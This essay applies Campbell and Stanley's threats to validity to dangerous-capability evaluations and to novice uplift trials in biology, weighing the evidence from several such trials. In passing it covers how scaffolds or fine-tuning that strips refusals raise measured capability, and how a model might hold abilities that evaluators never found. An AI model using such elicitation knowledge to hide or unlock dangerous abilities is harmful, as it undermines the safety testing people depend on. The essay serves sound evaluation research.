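# Campbell and Stanley's threats to validity applied to dangerous-capability evaluations of language models

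## The twelve threats of 1963 and what a dangerous-capability test is

In research design, a threat to validity is an explanation for a study's result other than the one the researchers claim. For example, pupils may score higher after a new course because they have got used to the test, whether or not they learned anything from the course. In 1963, the American psychologists Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley drew up the best-known list of such threats. It has twelve entries, and most of the examples come from classrooms.

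A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something seriously harmful, or help a person do it. The harms are usually cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists published safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, all of which tie decisions about releasing a model to thresholds of risk. Because a low score can clear a model for release and a high one can hold it back, it matters whether something other than the model's ability produced the score. Campbell and Stanley's list is an obvious place to look for such explanations, though it was compiled for research on schoolchildren and it is less clear that it suits software.

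### A chapter for people who experiment in schools

Campbell and Stanley wrote *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963) for educational researchers. It first appeared as a chapter of N. L. Gage's *Handbook of Research on Teaching*, and the preface to a 1966 reprint recommended it to the social sciences generally. They hoped that students without statistical training could follow most of it. Their model was W. A. McCall's 1923 manual, *How to Experiment in Education*. McCall complained that there were excellent books on the statistical handling of data but little help with getting data worth handling, and forty years later Campbell and Stanley thought this was still true. They also described how enthusiasm for school experiments in the 1920s soured once the experiments proved tedious, ambiguous and hard to repeat, and they wanted the next generation to expect the same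 difficulties. So they checked each of sixteen ways of arranging an experiment against the twelve threats.

The list distinguishes internal validity, which is whether the treatment made a difference in this particular experiment, from external validity, which is whether the effect extends to other populations, settings, treatments and measurements. An experiment without internal validity can't be interpreted. The question of external validity can never be answered completely, because every generalization goes beyond the sample and the researcher has to guess which differences matter.

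Campbell and Stanley illustrate the guessing with iron bars. Someone who experiments on teaching ignores the classroom's orientation in the earth's magnetic field but worries that a preliminary test will change the pupils. Someone who experiments on iron bars worries about the magnetic field instead, because it may affect the bars a lot, while weighing them beforehand does not change them. The external threats are therefore guesses about one kind of subject, and experiments on language models require new guesses.

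### The twelve threats

Eight of the twelve threats concern internal validity. Each can produce a difference between two measurements, or between two groups, even when the treatment had no effect.

1. History is any event other than the treatment that happens between the first measurement and the second. In 1940 a researcher named Collier had students read Nazi propaganda and measured how their attitudes changed; while they were reading, France fell, which seems likelier to have moved their attitudes than the propaganda did.
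2. Maturation is change that comes with the passage of time itself, as when participants grow older, hungrier, more tired or more bored.
3. Testing is the effect of taking one test on the score in the next: people new to IQ tests gain as much as three to five points on average at a second sitting, though nobody has told them what they got wrong.
4. Instrumentation is a change in the measuring device or in the people who do the scoring, such as a teacher whose standards drift between the first pile of essays and the second.
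5. Statistical regression is the return of extreme scores toward the average on a second measurement, which appears whenever researchers pick participants because their first scores were extreme.
6. Selection is a difference that existed between the groups before the treatment, because different kinds of people ended up in each.
7. Experimental mortality is the loss of different kinds of people from each group. A researcher who discards everyone who missed the special lessons, for example, leaves the treated group with the conscientious and the healthy.
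8. Selection-maturation interaction is a difference in how fast the groups would have changed anyway. Students on a psychology course at the naval academy in Annapolis raised their scores for social confidence from 43.26 to 51.42 while a class from another year barely moved, from 55.82 to 56.78, but students in the first group's year may have been gaining confidence with or without the course.

The other four threats concern external validity. In these cases the treatment did have an effect, but the effect may not occur elsewhere.

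9. The reactive effect of testing is a change in how people respond to the treatment because they took a test beforehand. An audience that has just answered a hundred questions about antisemitism will not watch *Gentleman's Agreement*, a film against prejudice, in the way that an audience enjoying the love story does.
10. The interaction of selection and treatment is an effect that holds only for the kind of people in the study. If nine school systems refuse an experiment and a tenth accepts, the tenth almost certainly has higher morale and less fear of inspection than the average, and the treatment may work only in places like it.
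11. Reactive arrangements are features of the experimental setting that let people know they are in an experiment, so that they guess at its purpose or put on a performance.
12. Multiple-treatment interference is what earlier treatments leave behind in people who receive several. Many of Hermann Ebbinghaus's findings about memory hold for people who have already learned dozens of lists of nonsense syllables and fail for people learning a single one.

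Regression is the hardest of these to see. Campbell and Stanley explained it in elementary terms because even students who had taken advanced statistics courses kept missing it. Suppose that a test has a mean of 10, that scores at two sittings correlate at .50 with the same spread each time, and that nobody's ability changes. The best prediction of a second score is then the mean plus the correlation times the distance of the first score from the mean. For pupils who scored 7, this gives 10 + .50 × (7 − 10) = 8.5, which is halfway back to the mean without any teaching. A school that picks these pupils for remedial teaching will see an average improvement of 1.5 points and will probably credit the teaching. The same arithmetic works backwards in time. Pupils who score 7 at the second sitting averaged 8.5 at the first, so a careless reader could conclude that everyone was getting worse.

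Simple arithmetic also shows the difference between the first eight threats and the last four. If the treatment adds *t* to a pupil's score and outside events add *h*, the treated group gains *t* + *h*, an untreated group gains *h*, and subtraction leaves *t*. Subtraction removes any internal threat that affects both groups equally. But if a preliminary test makes pupils more receptive, adding *g* to the effect of the treatment, the treated group gains *t* + *g* + *h*, the untreated group still gains *h*, and subtraction leaves *t* + *g*. This result is correct only for pupils who took the preliminary test, and random assignment does not make it correct for anyone else.

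### X, O and R

Campbell and Stanley diagrammed their designs using X for exposure to the treatment, O for an observation or measurement, and R for random assignment to groups. Each row is one group, and time runs from left to right. A dashed line between two rows means that the groups were not formed at random. Four of the sixteen designs are enough for most purposes.

```
One-shot case study                      X    O


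Static-group comparison                  X    O


- - - - -


O


Pretest-posttest control group      R    O    X    O
                                    R    O         O


Posttest-only control group         R    X    O
                                    R         O
```

In the one-shot case study, a researcher measures a single group once, after the treatment. Campbell and Stanley thought this design had almost no scientific value because evidence requires at least one comparison, and here the researcher can compare the result only with what they suppose would have happened without the treatment. They called detailed measurement in such a study misplaced precision, and thought the researcher should halve the observations and use the effort saved to study a comparison group. A standardized test does not help much either, since the people who supplied its norms differ from the group being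 studied in too many ways to serve as a control.

The static-group comparison includes a group that did not receive the treatment, but there is no way to be sure the two groups were alike beforehand. Selection and mortality could therefore still explain a difference between them. Researchers often try to fix this by matching people on background characteristics. Campbell and Stanley objected to matching, which usually fails to make the groups equal and introduces regression toward the mean if they started far apart.

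In the pretest-posttest control group design, random assignment makes all eight internal threats affect both groups alike, provided that the researcher runs the sessions with some care. If all the treated pupils sit in one room and all the controls in another, a joke or a fire across the street affects only one group, and history is again a threat. The design cannot exclude the reactive effect of the pretest. The posttest-only design avoids this effect by omitting the pretest, which is less necessary than it may seem because chance already makes the groups equal within known limits. Almost all the agricultural experiments from which modern statistics grew had no pretest. Campbell and Stanley usually preferred the posttest-only design and thought that educational researchers greatly underused it.

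Campbell and Stanley pointed out that the blank space in the control group's row of a design diagram is a simplification, because the control group is doing something during that time. The experiment compares the treatment with that activity, and if nobody records the activity, nobody can say exactly what the treatment added.

Campbell and Stanley summarized this in tables, using a plus where a design controls a threat, a minus for a definite weakness, a question mark for a possible concern and a blank where the threat is irrelevant. They printed the tables with "extreme reluctance" because they expected them to be "too helpful", and they told readers not to respect a plus or minus unless they understood why it was there. This is good advice for anyone applying the tables to a new field, because the plus for the posttest-only design under "testing", for example, depends on facts about how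 a test affects a person.

### From two validities to four

In 1979 Campbell and Thomas Cook divided the two validities into four, and Shadish, Cook and Campbell's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (2002) kept the division with some adjustments. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the treatment and the outcome vary together, and by how much. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused that covariation. Construct validity concerns whether researchers have correctly named what they studied, such as whether a questionnaire measures prejudice or whether volunteers count as novices. For a test, this means whether it measures the ability it is said to measure. External validity concerns whether the causal relationship holds over other persons, settings, treatments and measures.

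The list of threats grew along with the types. The Incidental Economist's *Methods*, a post on a health-research blog, counts twelve in Campbell's first version of 1957, 33 in 1979 and 37 in 2002. Shadish and colleagues treat the lists as aids to thought that should gain new threats and lose obsolete ones with experience. They also report that Campbell later said he introduced external validity because students in the 1950s had got the idea that randomization took care of everything, and he wanted a name for the threats it didn't address.

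They pointed out that validity is a property of inferences, not designs, which corrects a way of speaking that the 1963 tables encourage. Even a randomized experiment can support a bad conclusion if half the participants leave, or if the researcher misdescribes what the outcome measured. Their opening example, which involves no treatment, is a horse known as Clever Hans that correctly answered arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to slight, unintended cues from people about when to start and stop, so observers were right that it gave correct answers but wrong to infer that it could do arithmetic.

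Researchers have already applied the four validities to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adopts them, adds a fifth principle about transparency, and derives 33 guidelines for trials in which people work with or without an AI system. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) apply the same four to experiments on how developers train models. Both works are about the effects of a treatment, but many safety claims don't involve one.

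### What evaluators test

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of writing by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token well. They then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Evaluators seldom rely on the prompt (the text a user supplies) alone. They put the model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, and they set a token budget, which limits how much text it may read and write in one attempt. They may also fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on a chosen set of examples, for instance to remove the refusals. Getting a model to perform as well as it can, by any of these means, is called elicitation.

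A score therefore describes a model combined with a particular prompt, scaffold and budget, and changing any of these can change the score. Evaluators who have a copy of the weights can restart the model from the same state as often as they like, and one attempt does not affect the next unless someone saves notes for the model. But they usually cannot inspect all of its training data, which may have included test questions or answers, a problem known as contamination.

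### Three claims in the old notation

Safety reports make many sorts of claim about dangerous capabilities. Three are common, and they need different designs.

**"Access to the model helps people."** This is a claim about a treatment. The treatment is access to the model, the outcome is how well people do at some task, and the design is usually the posttest-only control group:

```
R    X    O        people who have the model
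R         O        people who do not
```

It is usually called an uplift trial. Gupta and colleagues define uplift as a counterfactual increase in what a non-expert can do, meaning the part of the performance that comes from the model and would be missing with public tools alone. This matches the standard meaning of an effect, which Shadish and colleagues define as the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the treatment. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person at the same moment, so a randomized control group is the best available stand-in for the outcome without the treatment.

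All twelve threats apply here almost as Campbell and Stanley wrote them, since the subjects are people. Participants can get tired, drop out, or behave oddly because they know someone is watching. The remark about the blank space in the control row applies too. Controls in a drug trial normally cannot buy the drug themselves, but a control group without the model still has a search engine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, points out that search engines now have AI built into them and that participants can consult a commercial chatbot after hours.

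The notation also helps in reading a more complicated study. Gupta and colleagues divided non-experts into three groups for a planning exercise. One group worked without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Another worked without it for a day and stopped. The last had the model from the start and also worked for one day. To find out whether the model helps people who start from nothing, they compared the group that had it from the outset with everyone else's first-day work, which is a comparison between groups with and without X. To find out whether it helps people improve an existing plan, they compared the revising group with itself:

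```
O    X    O
```

Campbell and Stanley also used this design, the one-group pretest-posttest, as a bad example. A plan may well improve on a second day simply because its author has had a night to think (maturation) and a second attempt (testing), and no group in the study revised its plans without the model to show how large these effects were. The graders did not know which group a plan came from, which guards against one kind of instrumentation but does not remove the effect of the extra day from the score. The estimate for revising is therefore weaker evidence than the estimate for starting from nothing, although both come from the same study and graders.

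**"The new model is more dangerous than the old one."** Here the subjects are the models. Evaluators give both the same test and compare the scores. If X stands for whatever the developer did differently, the design is a static-group comparison:

```
X    O        new model
- - - - -
     O        old model
```

The dashed line shows that the changes were not randomly assigned to models. The two models differ in size, training data, training methods and age, any of which could explain the difference in scores. König and colleagues work through an example. Newer families of models reach a given benchmark score with much less compute than older ones. Better architectures may explain this, but training data has changed over the same years, and there is evidence that developers increasingly shape it to resemble benchmark tasks. Calendar time is confounded with both. They define the effect of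 a change as the expected outcome with it minus the expected outcome without it, with the rest of the training recipe held fixed. Measuring that directly requires training a very large model twice, which hardly anyone can afford.

How much selection matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A developer choosing an architecture needs to know which change raised the score, and selection prevents the comparison from showing that. Someone deciding whether to release the new model may not need to know, because the public will get all the changes together, and the model is equally dangerous whichever one is responsible. Selection is then no longer a flaw, but other threats still matter. If the evaluators tested the old model in spring and the new one in autumn, with a better scaffold and a larger token budget the second time, some of the rise comes from their own improved methods. This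 is instrumentation much as Campbell and Stanley described it. If the autumn model's training data included the test, the rise may be poor evidence of greater danger, which is a problem of construct validity.

**"This model cannot do it."** Safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe to release, often lean on a claim of this form. The evidence is that the model took a test and scored below some line:

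```
O  <  threshold
```

A dangerous-capability test has no treatment (X in Campbell and Stanley's notation), no second group and no second measurement. Even the one-shot case study, which Campbell and Stanley kept in their chapter mainly as a warning, had a treatment.

Strictly read, none of the twelve threats is defined for a claim that a model lacks a capability. History and maturation need an interval between two observations. Testing needs an earlier test, instrumentation needs a change in the instrument between occasions, and regression needs a second score for the first to regress to. Selection, mortality and selection-maturation interaction need two groups. The four external threats are ways the effect of a treatment, X, might fail to generalize, and without X there is no effect to generalize. Campbell and Stanley built the list to protect conclusions about differences, such as the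 difference between people with and without the model or between the new model and the old, whereas a claim of inability is about a level of capability.

The claim that a model cannot do a task still has an obvious rival explanation, which is that the model could have done it and the evaluators did not find out how. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing shows only that it failed under one arrangement of prompt, scaffold and training, and another arrangement might succeed. They give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, which at first succeeded with 5% of buffer overflows, a class of memory errors, in a test of exploiting software flaws. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime and no retraining, the same model reached 71% on a single attempt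 and 100% with several. An evaluator who treated scores above 50% as dangerous would have cleared the model on the first result but not on the second.

A score below the threshold shows only that the model fell short under the one arrangement of prompt, scaffold, token budget and fine-tuning that the evaluators tried. To conclude that the model is unable to reach the threshold, they would need to show that its highest score over every arrangement that matters is also below it. The elicitation shortfall is the difference between the score obtained and the best score that a stated amount of effort could obtain, and a single observation gives no information about its size.

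Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, but their discussion of misuse allows for a limited exception. When the worry is that a person will misuse a model, the only relevant methods are those that the person could find and has the resources to use. Evaluators who are better at finding and using such methods than the attackers could in principle rule them out. They might have a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it, which outsiders lack. That advantage disappears if someone steals the weights, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluators are better than attackers anyway. Still, evidence can support the claim that no one with certain resources can get the model to do something, though it probably cannot support the claim that the model cannot do it. When the worry is a model acting on its own,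 the narrower claim is not enough, because the model might draw on abilities that no human evaluator had found.

Psychologists who experiment on language models have met the same difficulty. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which sorts the threats in this research by validity type, puts it under construct validity as a dissociation between competence and performance, meaning that a model may have an ability but not show it under the test conditions. One of its examples is an apparent failure caused by a limit on output length. This classification seems right, because the score correctly records what the model did, and the mistake is to treat it as a measure of what the model can do. But classifying the problem does not solve it. Campbell and Stanley could point to random assignment as a remedy for the eight internal threats, but random assignment does not reveal an ability that the evaluators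 have failed to find.

### Four verdicts

When a study's subject is a language model or a person using one, each of the twelve threats falls into one of three categories. A fourth category is for threats that were not on the original list.

A threat *carries over* when the rival explanation is still possible and the original remedy, applied unchanged, still rules it out. Selection carries over to uplift trials, for example, because participants differ in skill and random assignment handles those differences just as it does in a school experiment.

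A threat *changes form* when it could still explain a result but the usual remedy fails. Selection, for example, is as much a problem when comparing two generations of a model as when comparing two school systems. The usual remedy is random assignment, but an evaluator cannot randomly assign which of two finished models is the new one.

A threat *drops out* of a study when the process behind it cannot occur there. Maturation drops out when the subject is a stored copy of a model with fixed weights, because the copy does not grow hungry or bored. It can still affect an uplift trial, because the participants are people, who do grow hungry. The verdict on a threat therefore depends on the study, and Campbell and Stanley feared that their tables would encourage verdicts made without reference to a particular one.

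A threat is *specific to models* when it has no close precedent in research with human subjects. This verdict is the hardest to justify, because a search for precedents can always miss one. *From Prompts to Constructs* lists version drift as a threat: a company updates a model without notice between two rounds of data collection, so researchers who return to the same model name are testing a different subject. Version drift somewhat resembles a change of instrument, which has been on the list since 1963, so it may not be specific to models even though nothing like it seems to happen with people.

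## A laboratory trial in which novices work with or without AI help

By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 was outscoring 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. A score like that shows that a model can answer questions about laboratory work, but not that someone who has never worked in a laboratory could use the answers. In the summer of 2025, a research group called Active Site ran an uplift trial to test whether such a person could.

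Most of Campbell and Stanley's threats apply to this trial because its subjects are people, but some of the remedies work less well than they did in schools.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people from the Boston area with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. The team then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025, in an equipped laboratory where the staff taught them only safety.

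The trial had five tasks. Three of them (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) formed a core sequence that represents the main steps of making a virus from its genetic code. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they could try as often as they liked. Before the trial began, the team registered its main outcome, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The trial is an example of what Campbell and Stanley call the posttest-only control group design.

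| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
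| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI help and five without, and none of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The AI group did finish cell culture about six days sooner on average. The team also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a group in which more people start a task will tend to be ahead at every later step of it too.

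### What a null result of this size excludes

The interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI help cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% among the controls and 40.4% in the AI group, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The controls succeeded about a third as often as planned. With five successes among the controls, the AI group would have needed thirteen to pass the team's test at the 5% level. The team calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

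Measured in percentage points, the trial's results exclude both the planned difference between the groups and the difference that forecasters predicted. The interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points in the controls' favor to 6.9 points in the AI group's favor, while the planned difference was 21.6 points. In the companion survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, subject experts and people with a strong record of forecasting expected rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a difference of 15 points. But expressed as ratios, the planned and predicted effects are 2.1 and 2.3, and both lie inside the trial's interval for the ratio.

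This is good evidence that access to a mid-2025 model did not raise the share of these novices who could do the work within eight weeks by 20 percentage points, but it is weak evidence against a doubling of a small chance of success. Which effect matters depends on how many people try. Doubling a 6.6% success rate adds, on average, less than one success among ten people and 66 among a thousand.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the fact. They estimated that, on a typical task, the success rate with AI help was 1.42 times the controls' rate, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They interpret this as a modest benefit with an upper limit of about 2.6 times the controls' rate. That limit is useful, but it depends on the assumption that five rather different tasks are similar enough for the results on each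 to improve the estimates for the others.

A trial that measured a different outcome had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and wrote code at a computer, with or without AI help. AI help raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17% and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87). The exception was a set of long-form virology problems, on which the two groups scored about the same. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, interprets the contrast with the laboratory trial as a sign that models help more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is plausible, but participants were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so differences between the people in the two trials could also contribute to the contrast. The contrast does establish that "uplift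 in biology" refers to at least two outcomes, and construct validity requires that an evaluator who measures one not report the other.

### An objection to testing for significance

Some researchers think trials like this should not test for significance at all. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees without laboratory experience spent about three days trying to get bacteria to make a particular protein. Five controls had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1. On the first attempt, one control and three AI users finished. After a second attempt, the totals were three and four. A chemical check then confirmed the protein for two controls and three AI users. Even the largest of these gaps, three against one, would arise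 by chance about one time in four if the AI made no difference.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue more generally that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for such studies, because people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They think regulators do not currently face a go or no-go choice that depends on a single answer, so a study should aim to record in detail where people went wrong. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, an error that a success rate would not have revealed. Their rule of thumb for sample size is one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure, so a 1% chance calls for about 100 people.

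The argument from variability seems wrong. Variation between people is the reason to assign them at random and to recruit more of them, and an average effect is still meaningful when individuals differ. The claim about decisions is also doubtful, since several developers tie a model's release to risk thresholds. Without a comparison, it is hard to know whether a vivid mistake matters, because the controls may have made an equally serious one that nobody found as memorable. Another problem with the pilot is that experts helped anyone who got stuck, which would have helped the weaker group more and made the gap smaller.

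They have a point when they recommend dividing a task into segments and scoring each one. In the laboratory trial, the results on the 22 steps were more informative than the nine completions. They also recommend a task that hardly any control can finish, so that any uplift can show. The Boston result suggests a limit to that advice, because hardly anyone in either group finished the core sequence, which left almost no successes to compare.

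*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating significance as a matter of degree, but it also sets a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, one-tenth of the threshold Hong and colleagues used. Under the stricter threshold, their trial would have needed nearly twice as many people to detect the difference they planned for. Reporting an interval with every estimate avoids much of the dispute over thresholds, because readers can see which effects are consistent with the data, whatever threshold they prefer.

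### The classic threats, one at a time

**Selection.** This threat applies to the trial, and so does Campbell and Stanley's remedy, random assignment. An independent statistician assigned participants at random, using numbers from a public source, and concealed the assignments from the staff. The groups were similar on most measures. Some differed, such as the number of people whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree (twelve in the AI group and three among the controls), but chance produces such differences and the intervals allow for them. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends collecting baseline data before randomization, but Hong and colleagues gave their baseline surveys at the fifth session, when people already knew which group they were in. Answers about confidence or attitudes to AI might have changed by then. This makes the surveys a weaker check on the randomization but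 doesn't affect the randomization itself.

Selection can still bias comparisons between single tasks. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, and 53 people in the AI group and 42 controls did so. Of these, 14 in the AI group (26%) and 9 controls (21%) went on to produce the virus. Roughly half of the AI group's apparent advantage at virus production therefore comes from more of its members reaching that task. The people who reached it were also no longer a random sample of their groups, so even the smaller gap is hard to interpret.

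Campbell and Stanley called dropout "experimental mortality." Twelve people in the control group and thirteen in the AI group left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis kept all 25 and counted any task they had not finished as a failure, which preserves the random assignment. A second analysis excluded them, and the AI group's advantage in cell culture became statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%, p = 0.025, compared with p = 0.059 when everyone is included). Two of the excluded people in each group had succeeded at cell culture, so the exclusions show no sign of favoring either group. The main analysis still deserves more weight, because the second excludes people for what they did after assignment.

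*Principles and Guidelines* seems to get the direction of bias backwards in its threat table's example of dropout. In the example, the controls who find the tasks hardest leave, so the remaining controls are more skilled, which supposedly inflates the apparent effect of AI. A more skilled control group would shrink that effect. The direction matters in a safety trial because the worse mistake is to conclude that a model gives no help when it does.

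Campbell and Stanley's threat of **maturation** carries over to this trial. Eight weeks is long enough for people to learn a good deal without help, and also to get bored. Both groups had the same eight weeks, so subtracting one group's results from the other's removes the change they shared. They also reported similar levels of effort and frustration throughout. The AI group also had to learn how to use the models, but that is part of the treatment.

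**Instrumentation.** The team changed several pass marks. It added an easier standard for pipetting on the second day because so few people were meeting the original one, and after the trial it lowered the requirement for virus production to a fifth of its original value. The people making these changes could not see which group would benefit. Two couriers who took no part in the scoring collected the samples, and the team mixed samples from both groups before measuring them. It also set the new mark before learning who had been in which group. The changes affect how hard it was to succeed, and therefore every rate in the table, but blind scoring makes them unlikely to have favored one group, as it would in a school experiment.

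**History.** Most outside events affect both groups, so their effects cancel out. But the groups worked in separate rooms, an arrangement that helped keep the controls from using the models but that Campbell and Stanley warned about. A faulty machine in one room would affect only one group. Each group had both morning and afternoon sessions, which gives some protection against a bad morning but doesn't help with a faulty machine. Hong and colleagues report no such incident. The threat applies here as Campbell and Stanley described it in 1963.

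Testing and regression pose little threat here. The trial had no pretest, and the team chose participants for their lack of experience rather than for extreme scores, which would tend to drift back toward the average.

### Sixteen interviews and nine challenges

The internal threats on Campbell and Stanley's list cause no unusual trouble in a trial of AI help, but people who run such trials report difficulties that the list does not cover well. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift trials, in fields that included biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and labor. They grouped the reported difficulties into nine challenges and rated how specific each one is to language models. The lowest rating, "intensified", means that the problem has precedents and the standard remedies still largely work. The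 middle rating, "transformed", means that the problem has precedents but the standard remedies are inadequate. The highest rating, "native", means that the problem arises from properties of language models and has weak precedents or none.

| Challenge | Rating by Paskov and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Choosing tasks that represent the real activity | Intensified |
| Deciding what the control group may use | Transformed |
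| Recruiting the right kind of participant | Intensified |
| Participants' differing and changing skill with AI | Transformed |
| Changes to the model during the study | Native |
| Control-group use of AI, and sharing between groups | Transformed |
| Participants' expectations of AI | Transformed |
| Reporting under commercial or security restrictions | Intensified |
| Interpreting results across models and over time | Intensified |

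The three ratings correspond fairly closely to "carries over", "changes form" and "specific to models". No rating covers threats that drop out, perhaps because people asked about their difficulties do not mention ones they no longer have. Two members of Paskov's team rated the challenges separately, and a third settled disagreements. The team describes the results as its own structured judgment, not an objective classification. Two of the team also worked on the Boston trial, so the trial is not an independent test of the ratings, but it shows how far the remedies succeeded in one laboratory.

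### When the treatment changes during the trial

The only "native" challenge is version drift, which occurs when a company updates the model during a trial. One interviewee, who was designing a cybersecurity study, found that a model had begun refusing more requests, though its name had not changed, and that the earlier version was no longer available. The interviewee said that researchers who missed such a change during a three-month study would be "comparing apples and oranges".

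The Boston trial openly changed its AI treatment while it was running. The team gave the AI group each new model as companies released it, adding GPT-5 on August 7, about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the end. A control group can't correct for this, because only the AI group received the new models, so their effect remains in the difference between the groups. Paskov and colleagues distinguish two cases. If an update reaches all the treated participants together, the comparison between groups stays valid, but it measures the effect of access to a changing set of models over a certain period. If the update reaches some of them before others, they no longer receive the same treatment, and internal validity suffers as well.

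The model updates in Boston reached the whole AI group at once, but they affected some tasks more than others. The team released the RNA quantification task only at session 23, so GPT-5 was available for a much larger share of the time participants had for that task than of the time they had for cell culture. A difference in uplift between the two tasks could therefore be partly due to a difference between models.

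It is debatable whether model version drift is a new threat. *Principles and Guidelines* gives it a separate entry, but its examples for two older threats also involve updates. Its example of history is a public release that changes what the controls do outside the study, and its example of instrumentation is a new interface that changes how the treated group works. Treatments can also change in other kinds of study, as when a teacher rewrites a course halfway through the term. Models hosted on a company's servers seem to differ in that the company can change the treatment for all its users at once without telling anyone, and the researcher may be unable to detect it. A team running its own stored copy would not face this problem, so the threat belongs to hosted services more than to language models as such. Paskov and colleagues propose that companies guarantee a fixed version for the length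 of a study, which would give researchers much the same protection as a stored copy.

### What the control group has and what it uses

Hong and colleagues blocked the AI summaries on search engines and every other AI tool they knew of, so their control group used a version of the internet that the public no longer had. This was a reasonable way to find out whether AI helps novices at all. But a developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know how much that model adds to the ones people already have, and a control group without AI cannot show that. The AI group also had access to models from three companies, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of any one model.

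Paskov and colleagues rate the long-standing challenge of designing control groups "transformed" because AI is now part of so many ordinary tools that a realistic alternative is hard to define. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had automatic completion before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so a study with a control group "without AI" still compares Copilot with an earlier tool. The usual solution is to let the control group use whatever people normally use, but those tools now provide much of the AI help that the study is meant to test.

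A related threat is that controls use AI when they are not supposed to. Hong and colleagues supplied the computers and phones, blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, and forbade study at home. In the exit survey, 65 of the 76 controls said they had never used AI during the study, two said they had used it once, two said they had used it occasionally, and seven gave no answer.

The size of this threat can be estimated, unlike that of many others. If a share *c* of the controls use AI and gain as much from it as the treated group does, the observed difference is (1 − *c*) times the true one. If four of the 76 controls used AI, the effect would shrink by about 5%. If the seven who didn't answer had used it too, the effect would shrink by 14%, and a true difference of 20 points would still appear as 17. AI use on this scale cannot explain the null result. But people may underreport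 breaking a rule, and the share could be much larger in a longer or less closely supervised trial. Paskov and colleagues suggest an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty. They also note that paying people for good results makes them behave more like motivated attackers but gives the controls a reason to cheat.

### Skill with AI, and expectations of it

A model's help depends on what its user asks and whether the user can recognize a bad answer. Evaluators elicit a model's capabilities when they test it alone, but participants do this in an uplift trial, so any shortfall in elicitation becomes part of the treatment. Use of the models in the AI group ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. For molecular cloning, the models often recommended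 the wrong materials, and although the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, it requested the right ones at about the same rate as the controls. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Hong and colleagues suggest that using models well takes more skill than a four-hour course provides. Their data neither confirm this nor rule it out. Heavier users did not do significantly better at cell culture, but the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.71 to 2.73. Participants also chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

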